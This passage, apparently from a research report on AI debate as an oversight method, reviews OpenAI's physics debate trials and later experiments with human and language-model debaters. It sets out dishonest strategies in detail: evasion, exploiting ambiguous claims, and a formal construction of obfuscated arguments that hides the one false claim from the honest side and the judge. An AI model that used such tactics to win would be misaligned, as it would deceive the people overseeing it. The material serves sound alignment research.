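Suppose that 70% of the uninformed debaters choose the truth and that the message raises this to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent choices needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

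The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two products measure how much individual choices vary in each group. With 580 debaters in 290 pairs, the prizes would cost $2,900, though the judges and everyone's time would cost more. Detecting a smaller rise, from 70% to 75%, would take about 1,250 choices per group.

The choices must be independent, so 36 people choosing eight times each can't replace 290 people choosing once. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for instance, each judge completed 8.8 debate tasks on average, while each of Carro and colleagues' judges saw one debate. If the correlation between a debater's own choices is 0.5, eight of them give less information than two independent choices. The experiment would then need about 163 people in each group, each choosing eight times.

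A rise to 80% would be evidence that the rules are behaviourally incentive compatible, but the message might also work by reminding people about correctness. Two more groups could help to rule this out. They would get the same two messages but receive $5 whether they won or lost, so they would have nothing to gain from knowing the odds. If the message has no effect on them, the prize probably explains the rise in the other groups. Detecting a larger effect with prizes than with flat pay would take about 620 people in each of the four groups, assuming that 70% of people on flat pay choose the truth whichever message they get. The flat-pay groups would also show how many people choose the truth when winning earns nothing extra, perhaps because they dislike lying.

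The same test is worth running on questions where q is only 0.4. If players respond to the money, telling them that q is 0.4 should make them less honest. If 70% remain honest whatever value of q they are told, their honesty doesn't depend on the rules, and the experiment gives little reason to expect honesty from an AI system trained to win. If players didn't change their behavior when told that q is 0.6, the result would be harder to interpret, because honesty is then worth only $1 per debate. They might respond if the prize were $50 and honesty were worth $5.

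### What still needs testing with people

UK AISI has asked for experiments with human players through the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* calls for small trials to improve the design of such experiments, and for two larger experiments. One would run prover-estimator debate with people and measure how well it works. The other would try to replicate the benefit of cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020, after people debated physics problems at OpenAI. UK AISI also wants to know how small changes to the inputs of an oversight game affect its outcome, and knew of no earlier work on this question.

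Both of the larger experiments are awkward to run. Cross-examination requires questioning a debater as it was earlier in the debate. A developer can save a snapshot of an AI system for this, but a person can't forget what she has said since. In prover-estimator debate, the stakes multiply each round by a ratio that depends on how much error the argument can tolerate. If the tolerance is ten percentage points, the ratio must be at least 10. At a ratio of 10, a game that starts at 10 cents reaches $10 in the third round and $1,000 in the fifth. Alice can also lose money, so the experimenter would have to give her some to start with or keep the game very short.

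As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of prover-estimator debate with human players or a replication of the 2020 finding on cross-examination. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried prover-estimator debate with small language models in both roles and found that training didn't make them truthful. But they trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims, whereas under the original rules it gains what the prover loses, so their result is weak evidence of how people would respond to the original incentives. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a form of cross-examination, but only mathematically. Carro and colleagues' experiments with human judges, published in October 2026, included neither prover-estimator debate nor cross-examination.

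More such work may follow. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the programme's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of them, which concern a safer design for AI systems, the economics of incentives and information, and more predictable training. None of the three is a trial of debate with people. Applications are now closed, and UK AISI considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

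## What happened when people defended wrong answers in OpenAI's debates?

In 2019 and 2020, a small team at OpenAI had people debate physics questions and looked for lies that would win. When the team found one, it changed the rules to stop it and tried again. By the end of 2020, the team had changed the rules to address several kinds of dishonest play, but it had no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

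In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first half of this work and explain its purpose with the example of a hired physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. Rules that gave human experts a reason to answer honestly might also work for training AI systems. If nobody could find such rules for people, training an AI system with superhuman expertise would probably be difficult too.

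Each debate had two debaters who understood the physics and a judge who didn't. The team assigned one debater to defend the correct answer and be honest throughout, and the other to defend a clearly worse answer. They aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful reasoning but little mathematics. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. Many people find this confusing even after an explanation.

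Good questions were hard to find. For one about a slinky, videos showed what the spring did, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. Several other questions looked promising until someone tried to argue for the "wrong" answer and noticed that it could be right on a reasonable reading of the question.

### The early trial with crowdworkers

At first, debaters took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. OpenAI planned to show many transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before reading anything and, harder to beat, their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct answer or an incorrect one.

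The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could also question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, which means careless judging couldn't be the whole problem.

The team then replaced the statistical comparison with the 90% target, partly because a high standard takes fewer debates to test. It also wanted the people involved to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage, a much more subjective standard.

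### Evasion and framing

In a free-form debate, the dishonest debater could ignore the honest debater's questions, pretend to misunderstand them or complain that they were too vague to answer. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" density meant and added a new question, to stall and take control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Often both sides repeated their most persuasive points.

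A more attentive judge might not have helped. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave the example of someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The listener can't tell which alleged mistake to examine, however closely she follows. The physicists do know, so the rules should use their knowledge.

Alice could also win by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. If her case was compelling and Bob spent the debate attacking it, he tended to do worse than if he had been the one building a case.

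The team responded by making the debate symmetric and splitting it into rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time, and each had to build a case as well as attack the other's. Each supported an answer with two to four claims totaling at most 250 characters, then objected to the opponent's claims. A debater could concede or contest each objection. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and this process, called recursion, continued until the debaters had nothing left to contest or reached the round limit. The judge then decided the last, narrowest dispute, and whoever won it won the debate.

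This prevents Alice from changing the subject, but someone has to choose which objection to pursue. The 2019 rules cautiously left the choice to the dishonest debater. A later version picked a debater at random each time. Whenever Alice was picked, she could return to the same question and keep the debate from reaching a point the judge could settle. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a remedy in which a debater must give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic.

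The scheme works only if Bob knows where Alice's mistake is. Suppose each choice uses up one point and winning the debate earns ten. Bob can spend three points on choices, expose the mistake and still finish seven points ahead. Alice can spend points too, but she won't find a mistake if Bob hasn't made any.

Splitting the argument into claims gave debaters a new way to frame it misleadingly, because Bob had to pick one claim to pursue even if all of them were true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported when taken together, and Bob could pursue that question instead of a claim.

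### Ambiguity

Short, separate claims also made it easier to exploit ambiguous words. Alice could argue that X is true and that X implies her answer, when X was true in one sense but implied her answer only in another sense, in which it was false. If Bob disputed that X was true, she would use the first sense, and if he disputed the implication, she would use the second. Philosophers call a similar trick the motte-and-bailey fallacy.

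In the iceberg debates, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more, because it floats lower. But the air bubble no longer displaces any water, so the total stays the same. The argument sounds right only if "the iceberg" means the ice in one step and the ice plus the air in the next. An honest debater could point this out, but doing so within the character limit was difficult and didn't reliably persuade judges.

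A rule against ambiguous claims wouldn't have worked either. At 250 characters a round, honest debaters were bound to say ambiguous things as well.

The team's solution was cross-examination. Bob can question a copy of Alice as she was when she made a statement, before she knew which part of her argument he would attack, and then quote her answer to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless Bob quotes it.

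Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but Alice says nine. Bob gets her to narrow this to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, she needs three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two "between 5 and 10".

If "between" includes 5, there are two primes, 5 and 7, but she has counted 5 twice, so her two figures don't add up to the number of primes up to 10. If it excludes 5, her figures cover the range without overlap, but only 7 is left and the second claim is false. Without cross-examination, she can wait to see which part Bob attacks before deciding what she meant. With cross-examination, Bob first asks what "between" means. In the example, she says it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so he disputes the second claim and wins. If she had included 5, he would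 have disputed the addition.

Alice might try to avoid getting caught by answering at random, so the rules let Bob ask perhaps ten copies and show the judge whichever answers he likes. If each copy is equally likely to choose either meaning, the chance that all ten agree is only 1 in 512, so Bob can almost always show a contradiction. The rule could also hurt an honest debater who is slightly inconsistent. If a person would give an unusual answer 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten copies gives it.

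### Cross-examining a person

People can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes. In one, backtracking, the debaters tell each other in advance as much as possible about how they would answer questions. If Alice gives an answer that Bob didn't expect, they return to the point where she made the statement, settle its meaning and continue from there. This requires good faith, even from the debater whose job is to win by deception, because a losing debater could backtrack repeatedly to avoid defeat. The team relied on good faith because it only wanted to imitate rules that would bind an AI system.

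The other substitute uses teams of two. In the 2019 version, Alice's partner sees the debate only up to her original statement and answers Bob's question separately. Bob's partner then sees both answers and tries to guess which came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins, on the theory that Alice must have changed her answer to suit the later debate.

The team hadn't tested this version when it published the rules, and a reader soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of persuading the judge should demand a guess immediately. A liar with a 30% chance of winning could raise it to 50% this way. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were describing a simpler arrangement in which the partner answers for Alice. This gives Alice a reason to write clear notes about what she means, because her partner has to rely on them.

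Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. They didn't publish win rates with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Their stronger argument was that, in theory, debaters with unlimited computing power who can cross-examine each other can settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE, the limit for ordinary debate.

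### What judges had to assume

The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Judges could therefore rule against a debater as soon as they found convincing evidence of a lie, and could accept anything both debaters agreed on. This is easier than weighing two whole arguments against each other.

The assumption that one debater is honest was true in these trials because the team had assigned someone that role. If people chose their own sides, both might lie, and the judge would believe whatever falsehoods they agreed on. Barnes and colleagues replied that honesty is still the best strategy as long as an honest debater beats every kind of liar more than half the time.

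They were less sure that players would learn to do so. A debater who cuts her lies from ten to five may lose just as often if judges reward only complete honesty. One reader of the report suggested that the more frequent liar would usually get caught first, so telling fewer lies would still help. But that depends on judges punishing lies about side issues, which the liar can dismiss as irrelevant.

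Judges also had to decide how to treat claims that nobody contested. In response to *How should AI debate be judged?*, a post by the forum user abramdemski (2020), Christiano proposed that if there is time left and nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it. That is reasonable if Bob stays silent because the statement is true, but he might also stay silent because he can't find the flaw in it.

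### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes ran into this problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, it must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, a law of fluid flow, to argue that the pressure is higher in one pipe, so its water goes further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

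The perpetual motion argument might still have persuaded a judge, but the rules were meant to narrow the dispute to one small claim so that a judge wouldn't have to compare two long arguments about a subject she doesn't understand. An honest debater who can't find the flaw doesn't know which claim to pick.

A year later, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a dishonest debater could probably do this deliberately, for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater, Alice, starts with a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer, and then defends each of these statements in the same way. Eventually she is either defending something true or has been allowed to assume so many false things that her answer follows easily.

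Their formal example shows why Bob can't find the flaw. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement, F. She picks an unrelated statement, A, that both debaters consider as likely to be true as false, and claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. So if A is false, claim 1 is wrong and claim 2 is right, and if A is true, it is the other way round. Exactly one claim is wrong, but Bob has no idea which. Alice then splits both claims again, using two more statements, B and C, that are also as likely to be true as false:

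- 1.1: If B, then A.
- 1.2: If claim 1.1 is true, then A.
- 2.1: If C, then claim 2.
- 2.2: If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2.

| The facts | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | 1.1 |
| A is false, B is false | 1.2 |
| A is true, C is true | 2.1 |
| A is true, C is false | 2.2 |

Each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. Bob knows that F is false, but if he has to pick a claim for the judge to examine, he has less than a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. The judge will almost always find that the claim Bob picked is true, and Bob will lose. He could pay to choose the topic in every round, but the payments would be wasted.

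Bob can tell the judge that there is probably a mistake he can't find, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. The judge can't tell the two cases apart by length alone, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano drafted an honest argument that had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete, and many of those claims could each have undermined it if they were wrong.

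Debaters could express doubt by stating probabilities, but this needed careful scoring. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the judge rewards whoever turns out closer, Alice can say 99.99% and beat an opponent who honestly says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead used a scoring rule, a formula that gives points based on the stated probability and whether the claim turns out to be true. Under a logarithmic rule of this kind, Alice would gain about 0.02 points in each of those 98 cases compared with saying 98%, but lose about 5.3 points in each of the other two, so exaggerating would lower her total score.

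This still depends on the judge knowing what is true. In the argument with around 30 claims, the debaters' largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

One reader suggested holding a separate debate about whether Alice's argument is suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that Bob could explain his suspicion. An experienced physicist may feel that a problem is easier to approach through energy than through forces because that has worked before. This may be a good reason to distrust Alice's argument, but he can't demonstrate it to a layperson step by step. Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and quote from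 each other's. Barnes replied that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

Later rules, such as those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, are designed to make obfuscation unprofitable, but they favour honesty only under certain conditions.

### How strong the evidence is

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done, and that they hadn't robustly shown that obfuscated arguments work. The researchers had constructed a number of these arguments, looked them over and become convinced that they work. In reply to a reader, Barnes added that the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

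The conclusion has nonetheless been influential. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites the 2020 report when it names obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats them as an unsolved problem. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites later papers that give their own views on how relevant and tractable the problem is.

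The two OpenAI reports describe lies that worked "often" or "frequently" but give no win rate for any version of the rules, so it is hard to tell when lying was the better strategy. Rules can miss the 90% target and still reward honesty. In Ana's ten-dollar debate, for example, honesty was the better strategy whenever the honest side won more than half the time. The early free-form debates may also have rewarded honesty while missing the target.

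Obfuscation is a more serious threat to honesty. In the example with 1,024 claims, Ana would earn almost the whole $10 by lying to an honest opponent, so lying would be her best response. Even if the judge declared every such debate a draw and split the prize, lying would earn her $5, the same as telling the truth. Barnes told Filan that she was just as worried about liars forcing draws as about their winning, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless. But the example assumes that Bob has no idea where the flaw is. A real physicist might have a hunch, and even a modest one could matter. If he were right 80% of the time at each of ten splits, he would find the flaw in about 11% of debates instead of 0.1%.

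The people who wrote the rules also chose the questions and played in some of the debates. This put them in a good position to find weaknesses, and a single winning lie is enough to show that a set of rules can fail. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence that the rules work, since a liar who knows the rules less well, or thinks differently, might try something they hadn't considered. It would also prove little about AI systems. Barnes thought that people might simply be bad at inventing obfuscated arguments because they don't usually think that way, and that they could become very good at it with training.

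In August 2020, Barnes asked for outside volunteers in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. They would play the dishonest role against trained honest debaters, and judges would have five minutes for the final round. OpenAI offered people $30 an hour to train as honest debaters. It might also offer prizes for dishonest wins if the first volunteers failed to break the protocol.

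Because the debaters were assigned sides, these debates don't measure how often people would choose to lie. A player free to choose might never discover obfuscation or might find it too much work. The volunteers wouldn't have been typical either, since Barnes was looking for people who were very good at deception and already believed that a dishonest strategy should win.

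## Did honest debaters win in later experiments with people?

In later experiments, debaters who defended the correct answer won more than half the time. The OpenAI team had published no win rates, but from 2022 other researchers counted how often human judges picked the correct answer. When one debater defends that answer and the other defends an incorrect one, the judge's accuracy is also the honest win rate, or q in Ana's debate. That rate ranged from about 58% to 88%. The debaters were people in some experiments and language models in others, and the experimenters always assigned the sides.

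### Freelance writers and hurried judges

The first two experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for answers chosen in advance, about half of them wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The writers never saw the opposing argument. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and averaged about $21 an hour.

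The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents if they got it right. They had 90 seconds to read the story, the quotations and the arguments. In other rounds they saw the story and quotations without the arguments, or only the story. They were most accurate with the story and quotations but no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone, so the quotations helped but the arguments didn't clearly help.

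The obvious objection was that a debate needs a reply. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired writers to rebut the earlier arguments, at about $20 an hour. The 16 judges, the better half of a group of 32, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. After reading the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% of the time, and abstained in the remaining 7.1% of cases. Leaving out the abstentions, the honest win rate was:

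72.2 / (72.2 + 20.7) ≈ 78%

Judges who saw the story and quotations but no arguments did slightly better, at 81% by the same calculation. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain when they were unsure, the rate was 83% both with and without arguments.

The arguments didn't help the judges, but the honest side still won about four times out of five. The judges could look at the story, which supported the correct answer even when no one argued for it well. If the prizes for honest and dishonest wins had been equal, debaters would have earned more by being honest.

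However, writers got a larger bonus for winning with an incorrect answer, because it was harder to do. The honest side won 78% of the time, 3.5 times as often as the dishonest side, so a bonus 3.5 times as large for an incorrect answer would have made both sides equally profitable.

### Trained debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues kept the stories but hid them from the judges. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. They were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with experience in Jewish legal argument. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Their hourly wage didn't depend on their score, but each extra round lowered their place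 on the leaderboard.

The honest side won 84% of 154 debates. In 96 consultancies, where one adviser argued alone, judges picked the correct answer 74% of the time. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Treating the debates as independent gives a 95% interval of about 78% to 90% for the honest win rate. But some debates shared a story, a question or a participant, so the true uncertainty is probably a little larger.

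Judges learned the answer even though the debaters quoted only 3.5% of the story on average. Some of the judges' mistakes came from questions whose official answers were unclear. From the debaters' ratings of how clear the answers were, Michael and colleagues estimated that even someone with the whole story would score only about 92.5%.

Lone advisers were much more successful at lying than debaters were. Those defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, often by withholding the passage that would have exposed them. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

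### AI debaters before human judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story but had language models argue both sides. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and then, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive. The software again marked genuine quotations. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. They didn't select for accuracy, because a supervisor who doesn't know the answers couldn't do that.

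These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

The other two studies did not use stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, copies of GPT-4o argued over claims about COVID-19, citing sources that the researchers supplied. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half sceptical. Across 448 debates, their accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it, but across 448 consultancies it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The study also covered claims about climate change, but only AI judges assessed those.

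Carro and colleagues picked ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and balanced their judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

The rise after debate was statistically significant, but an honest win rate of 57.6% may still be no better than even odds. The percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after it, which puts the 95% interval for the win rate at about 47% to 68%. Carro and colleagues also combined these judges with others in the study who read the same kind of debate before discussing it in a group. In the combined group, 61.3% answered correctly after the debate. That group is more than twice as large, which makes it more likely that the honest side had an advantage.

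| Experiment | Who argued | What judges could check | Honest win rate | Accuracy in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | The story, for up to five minutes | 78% to 83% | 81% to 83%, story and quotations |
| Michael and colleagues | Students and researchers | Quotations | 84% | 74%, one adviser |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations | 78% | 80%, one adviser |
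| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations | 88% | 78%, one adviser |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | GPT-4o | Cited sources | 70% | 60%, one adviser |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | The arguments alone | 58% | 49%, one adviser |

The honest side did best where judges could see verified passages from a text that settled the question. Such questions favor honest debaters more than most questions do. The researchers chose them because careful readers agreed on the answer, and a dishonest debater couldn't quote an invented scene. Khan and colleagues warned that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right. The lower rates for COVID-19 and little-known technologies fit this explanation, though those studies also used different debaters and recruited judges for their mistaken beliefs.

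### Why the first experiments found no benefit

Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons why debate helped their judges but not earlier judges. Their judges could question the debaters, the debates had no fixed length, and only the debaters could read the story. Since they changed all of these things at once, their own results can't show which change mattered. Other experiments rule out some of the simpler explanations.

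Judges don't seem to need live questioning. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges were equally accurate whether they took part in the debate or only read the finished transcript. The researchers had expected judges to do better when they could steer the debate towards whatever confused them.

A slightly longer deadline probably wouldn't have changed the result either. In a pilot for the first experiment, Parrish and colleagues gave judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds and found almost no difference. In the second experiment, five minutes was enough for most people to read everything the writers had produced, and the arguments still didn't help. Neither test shows what judges would have done with unlimited time.

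Quotations alone can't explain the difference, because the early judges had them too, but they do seem to matter a great deal in every version. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. An AI judge did better when it saw only the quotations than when it also saw the arguments, which is consistent with how human judges did in the first experiment. Free-form argument may help a liar more than it helps an honest debater.

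Debater skill is harder to assess. Students who compete in debates may well argue better than freelance writers, but two people graded a sample of the freelancers' arguments and rebuttals, and the average was above 7 out of 10. None of these experiments had both kinds of debater argue the same questions before the same judges.

The most plausible explanation is that the experiments gave judges different material to read and compared debate with different alternatives. In the early experiments, judges who saw no arguments still had the story and the best quotations from both sides, which is much of what a debate provides. They were right 81% of the time, which left little room for arguments to help. The later researchers compared debate with a lone expert who was wrong half the time, or with no help at all. They showed that two opposed experts are more useful than one unreliable expert, but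 not that human judges learn more from the experts' arguments than from their quotations. An experimenter could test this by hiding the story and giving some judges the full debate and others only the quotations.

### Whether skill helps the honest side

In debate, better debaters on both sides seem to help the honest one, while in consultancy, a better adviser makes the judge less accurate. Michael and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared people with GPT-4, which argued less well. Judges were more accurate with people than with GPT-4 in debates (84% versus 78%) and less accurate in consultancies (74% versus 80%), though neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 was also surprisingly bad at lying, as judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended a correct one.

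Khan and colleagues tested the pattern on a larger scale. With AI judges, verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. They checked part of this with people, who judged debates between two weaker models. Accuracy was lower than in any of their experiments with GPT-4 models, where it ranged from 86% to 92%.

One reason may be that the story contains more support for the correct answer, so skill at finding quotations helps the honest debater more. In the debates that human judges got wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater had picked poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of errors in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Michael and colleagues found a similar problem in 46% of the errors in their experiment, and inferred that the honest side had room to improve.

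But looking only at debates that the honest side lost is bound to turn up the honest side's mistakes. The liar's missed chances are in the debates that the honest side won, and they are harder to spot because somebody has to think of a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters might have overlooked strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily. The physics debates at OpenAI suggest that such strategies can take a while to find. Michael and colleagues didn't see obfuscated arguments cause much trouble, but there is less room for such arguments when a story settles the question.

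These experiments also mostly matched debaters of similar ability. Khan and colleagues rated their debaters on the Elo scale, which predicts the result of a chess game from the gap between the players' ratings. On that scale, an 88% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of:

400 × log₁₀(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 346 points

A liar who was 346 points more persuasive than the honest debater would therefore cancel the advantage of the truth. Khan and colleagues rated their best GPT-4-Turbo debater about 200 points above one that used GPT-3.5. If arguing for the truth adds 346 points to the weaker debater's rating, an honest GPT-3.5 debater would beat the stronger one only about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough because the ratings came from AI judges, and people seemed to rank the debaters somewhat differently.

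### Questions on which lying pays

The honest win rate of 84% is an average, like Ana's average q, so there may still be questions on which a debater does better by lying. Michael and colleagues held about one and a half debates per question on average, which is far too few to identify any such questions.

In the COVID-19 debates, the honest side's odds of winning varied with the kind of judge. Judges gave an answer and a confidence level before each debate, so the share who changed their minds shows how often the honest side won with each kind.

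| Judge's confidence before the debate | Honest win rate if the judge was right | Honest win rate if the judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 88% | 62% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 80% | 50% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 87% | 33% |

When a judge was strongly convinced of the wrong answer, the honest side won only a third of the time. At those odds, lying would earn Ana $1.67 more per debate than telling the truth, even though honesty earns $2 more on average at the overall rate of 70%. She can profit from this by guessing that the judge probably shares a common false belief. Michael and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their story debates, where the dishonest side had appealed to the judge's mistaken intuition in 29% of the errors.

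An honest debater's odds of winning also depend on the judge. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment got all 36 of their debates right, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. A debater facing a weaker judge would have had more reason to lie.

Combining several judges' verdicts raises average accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, pooling up to six verdicts and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Carro and colleagues also got their best result, 65.3%, with weighted voting. But voting strengthens whichever answer most judges favour, even if it is wrong. If five judges vote independently and each has a 40% chance of picking the truth, the majority picks it only 32% of the time. Voting would therefore help honest debaters win more often on most questions, but less often on those where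 judges tend to be wrong.

### What the truth would earn

The experiments measured how accurate judges were, but a more accurate judge doesn't always give a player a stronger reason to be honest. Suppose a lone adviser gets $10 whenever the judge believes her. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, lying advisers convinced the judge 40% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 74%, truthful advisers must have convinced the judge about 88% of the time if the two roles were equally common. An adviser would then earn $8.80 on average by telling the truth and $4.00 by lying, a difference of $4.80.

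In Ana's debate, with q at 0.84, honesty is worth only (0.84 − 0.5) × $10 = $3.40, because she and Ben can both defend the truth and share the expected winnings. If the rules guaranteed her an opponent on the other side, she would earn $8.40 by telling the truth and $1.60 by lying, so honesty would be worth $6.80.

The COVID-19 sessions had a similar result. Advisers with the correct answer convinced 84% of judges, and those with a wrong answer convinced 63%, counting both judges who agreed with the adviser at first and judges who didn't. In Ana's game, an adviser would earn about $2.10 more by being honest and a debater about $2.00 more, although judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debates.

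This calculation assumes that judges would stay as suspicious as they were in the experiments, where half of the advisers were wrong. If advisers could choose which side to argue and most of them told the truth, judges would learn to trust them, and the remaining liars would succeed more often. Debate is less vulnerable to this because when two debaters defend the only two possible answers to a question, the judge knows that one of them is wrong, however honest debaters usually are. That may be a better argument for debate than its higher accuracy, but testing it would require players who choose their own sides.

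### Nobody chose a side

None of these experiments let human debaters choose which answer to defend. Parrish and colleagues assigned the answers in both of their experiments, as did Michael and colleagues in theirs. The debaters in the remaining studies were language models, which didn't choose their answers either. Carro and colleagues' review of the field includes no experiment in which human debaters chose freely.

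An honest win rate of 84% therefore doesn't measure how many of the students would have told the truth if they had been free to lie. Some of them would have had practical reasons to be honest. The debaters had already read the story, so telling the truth took no extra research, while lying convincingly took work. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often needed longer to write their speeches, so they held back each speech until both were ready to keep the delay from revealing the liar. In Ana's game, the extra work of lying would make honesty more valuable, whereas having to do research makes it less valuable.

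The participants also took their assigned roles seriously, including the dishonest ones. In regular feedback sessions, they worked out that an adviser defending a wrong answer could say the story contained no contrary evidence when asked for some, or could appear cooperative when the judge became suspicious.

Debaters defending the correct answer didn't always play honestly either. In about one in twelve debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the correct answer had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. Some of these statements may have been slips, since debaters sometimes misread the story. But Michael and colleagues describe at least one debater with the correct answer who lost after lying deliberately, thinking a lie would work better than the truth.

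## Does honesty win when work is split up or checked in rounds?

In the debates described so far, judges heard both sides argue about the whole question. Recursive checking is meant for questions too large for any one judge to follow, and it splits them into parts. Ought, a nonprofit that tested the idea with human participants, called it factored cognition. People break the thinking behind a hard question into "small, mostly context-free pieces", and whoever supervises a piece doesn't need to know the big picture (Ought, 2018).

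The approach assumes that if people answer and check every piece honestly, the supervisor can trust the whole. This is true only if the pieces combine into the full answer and small mistakes don't accumulate.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on 20 steps, all of which must be right, and each step independently has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that the whole answer is right is only:

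0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

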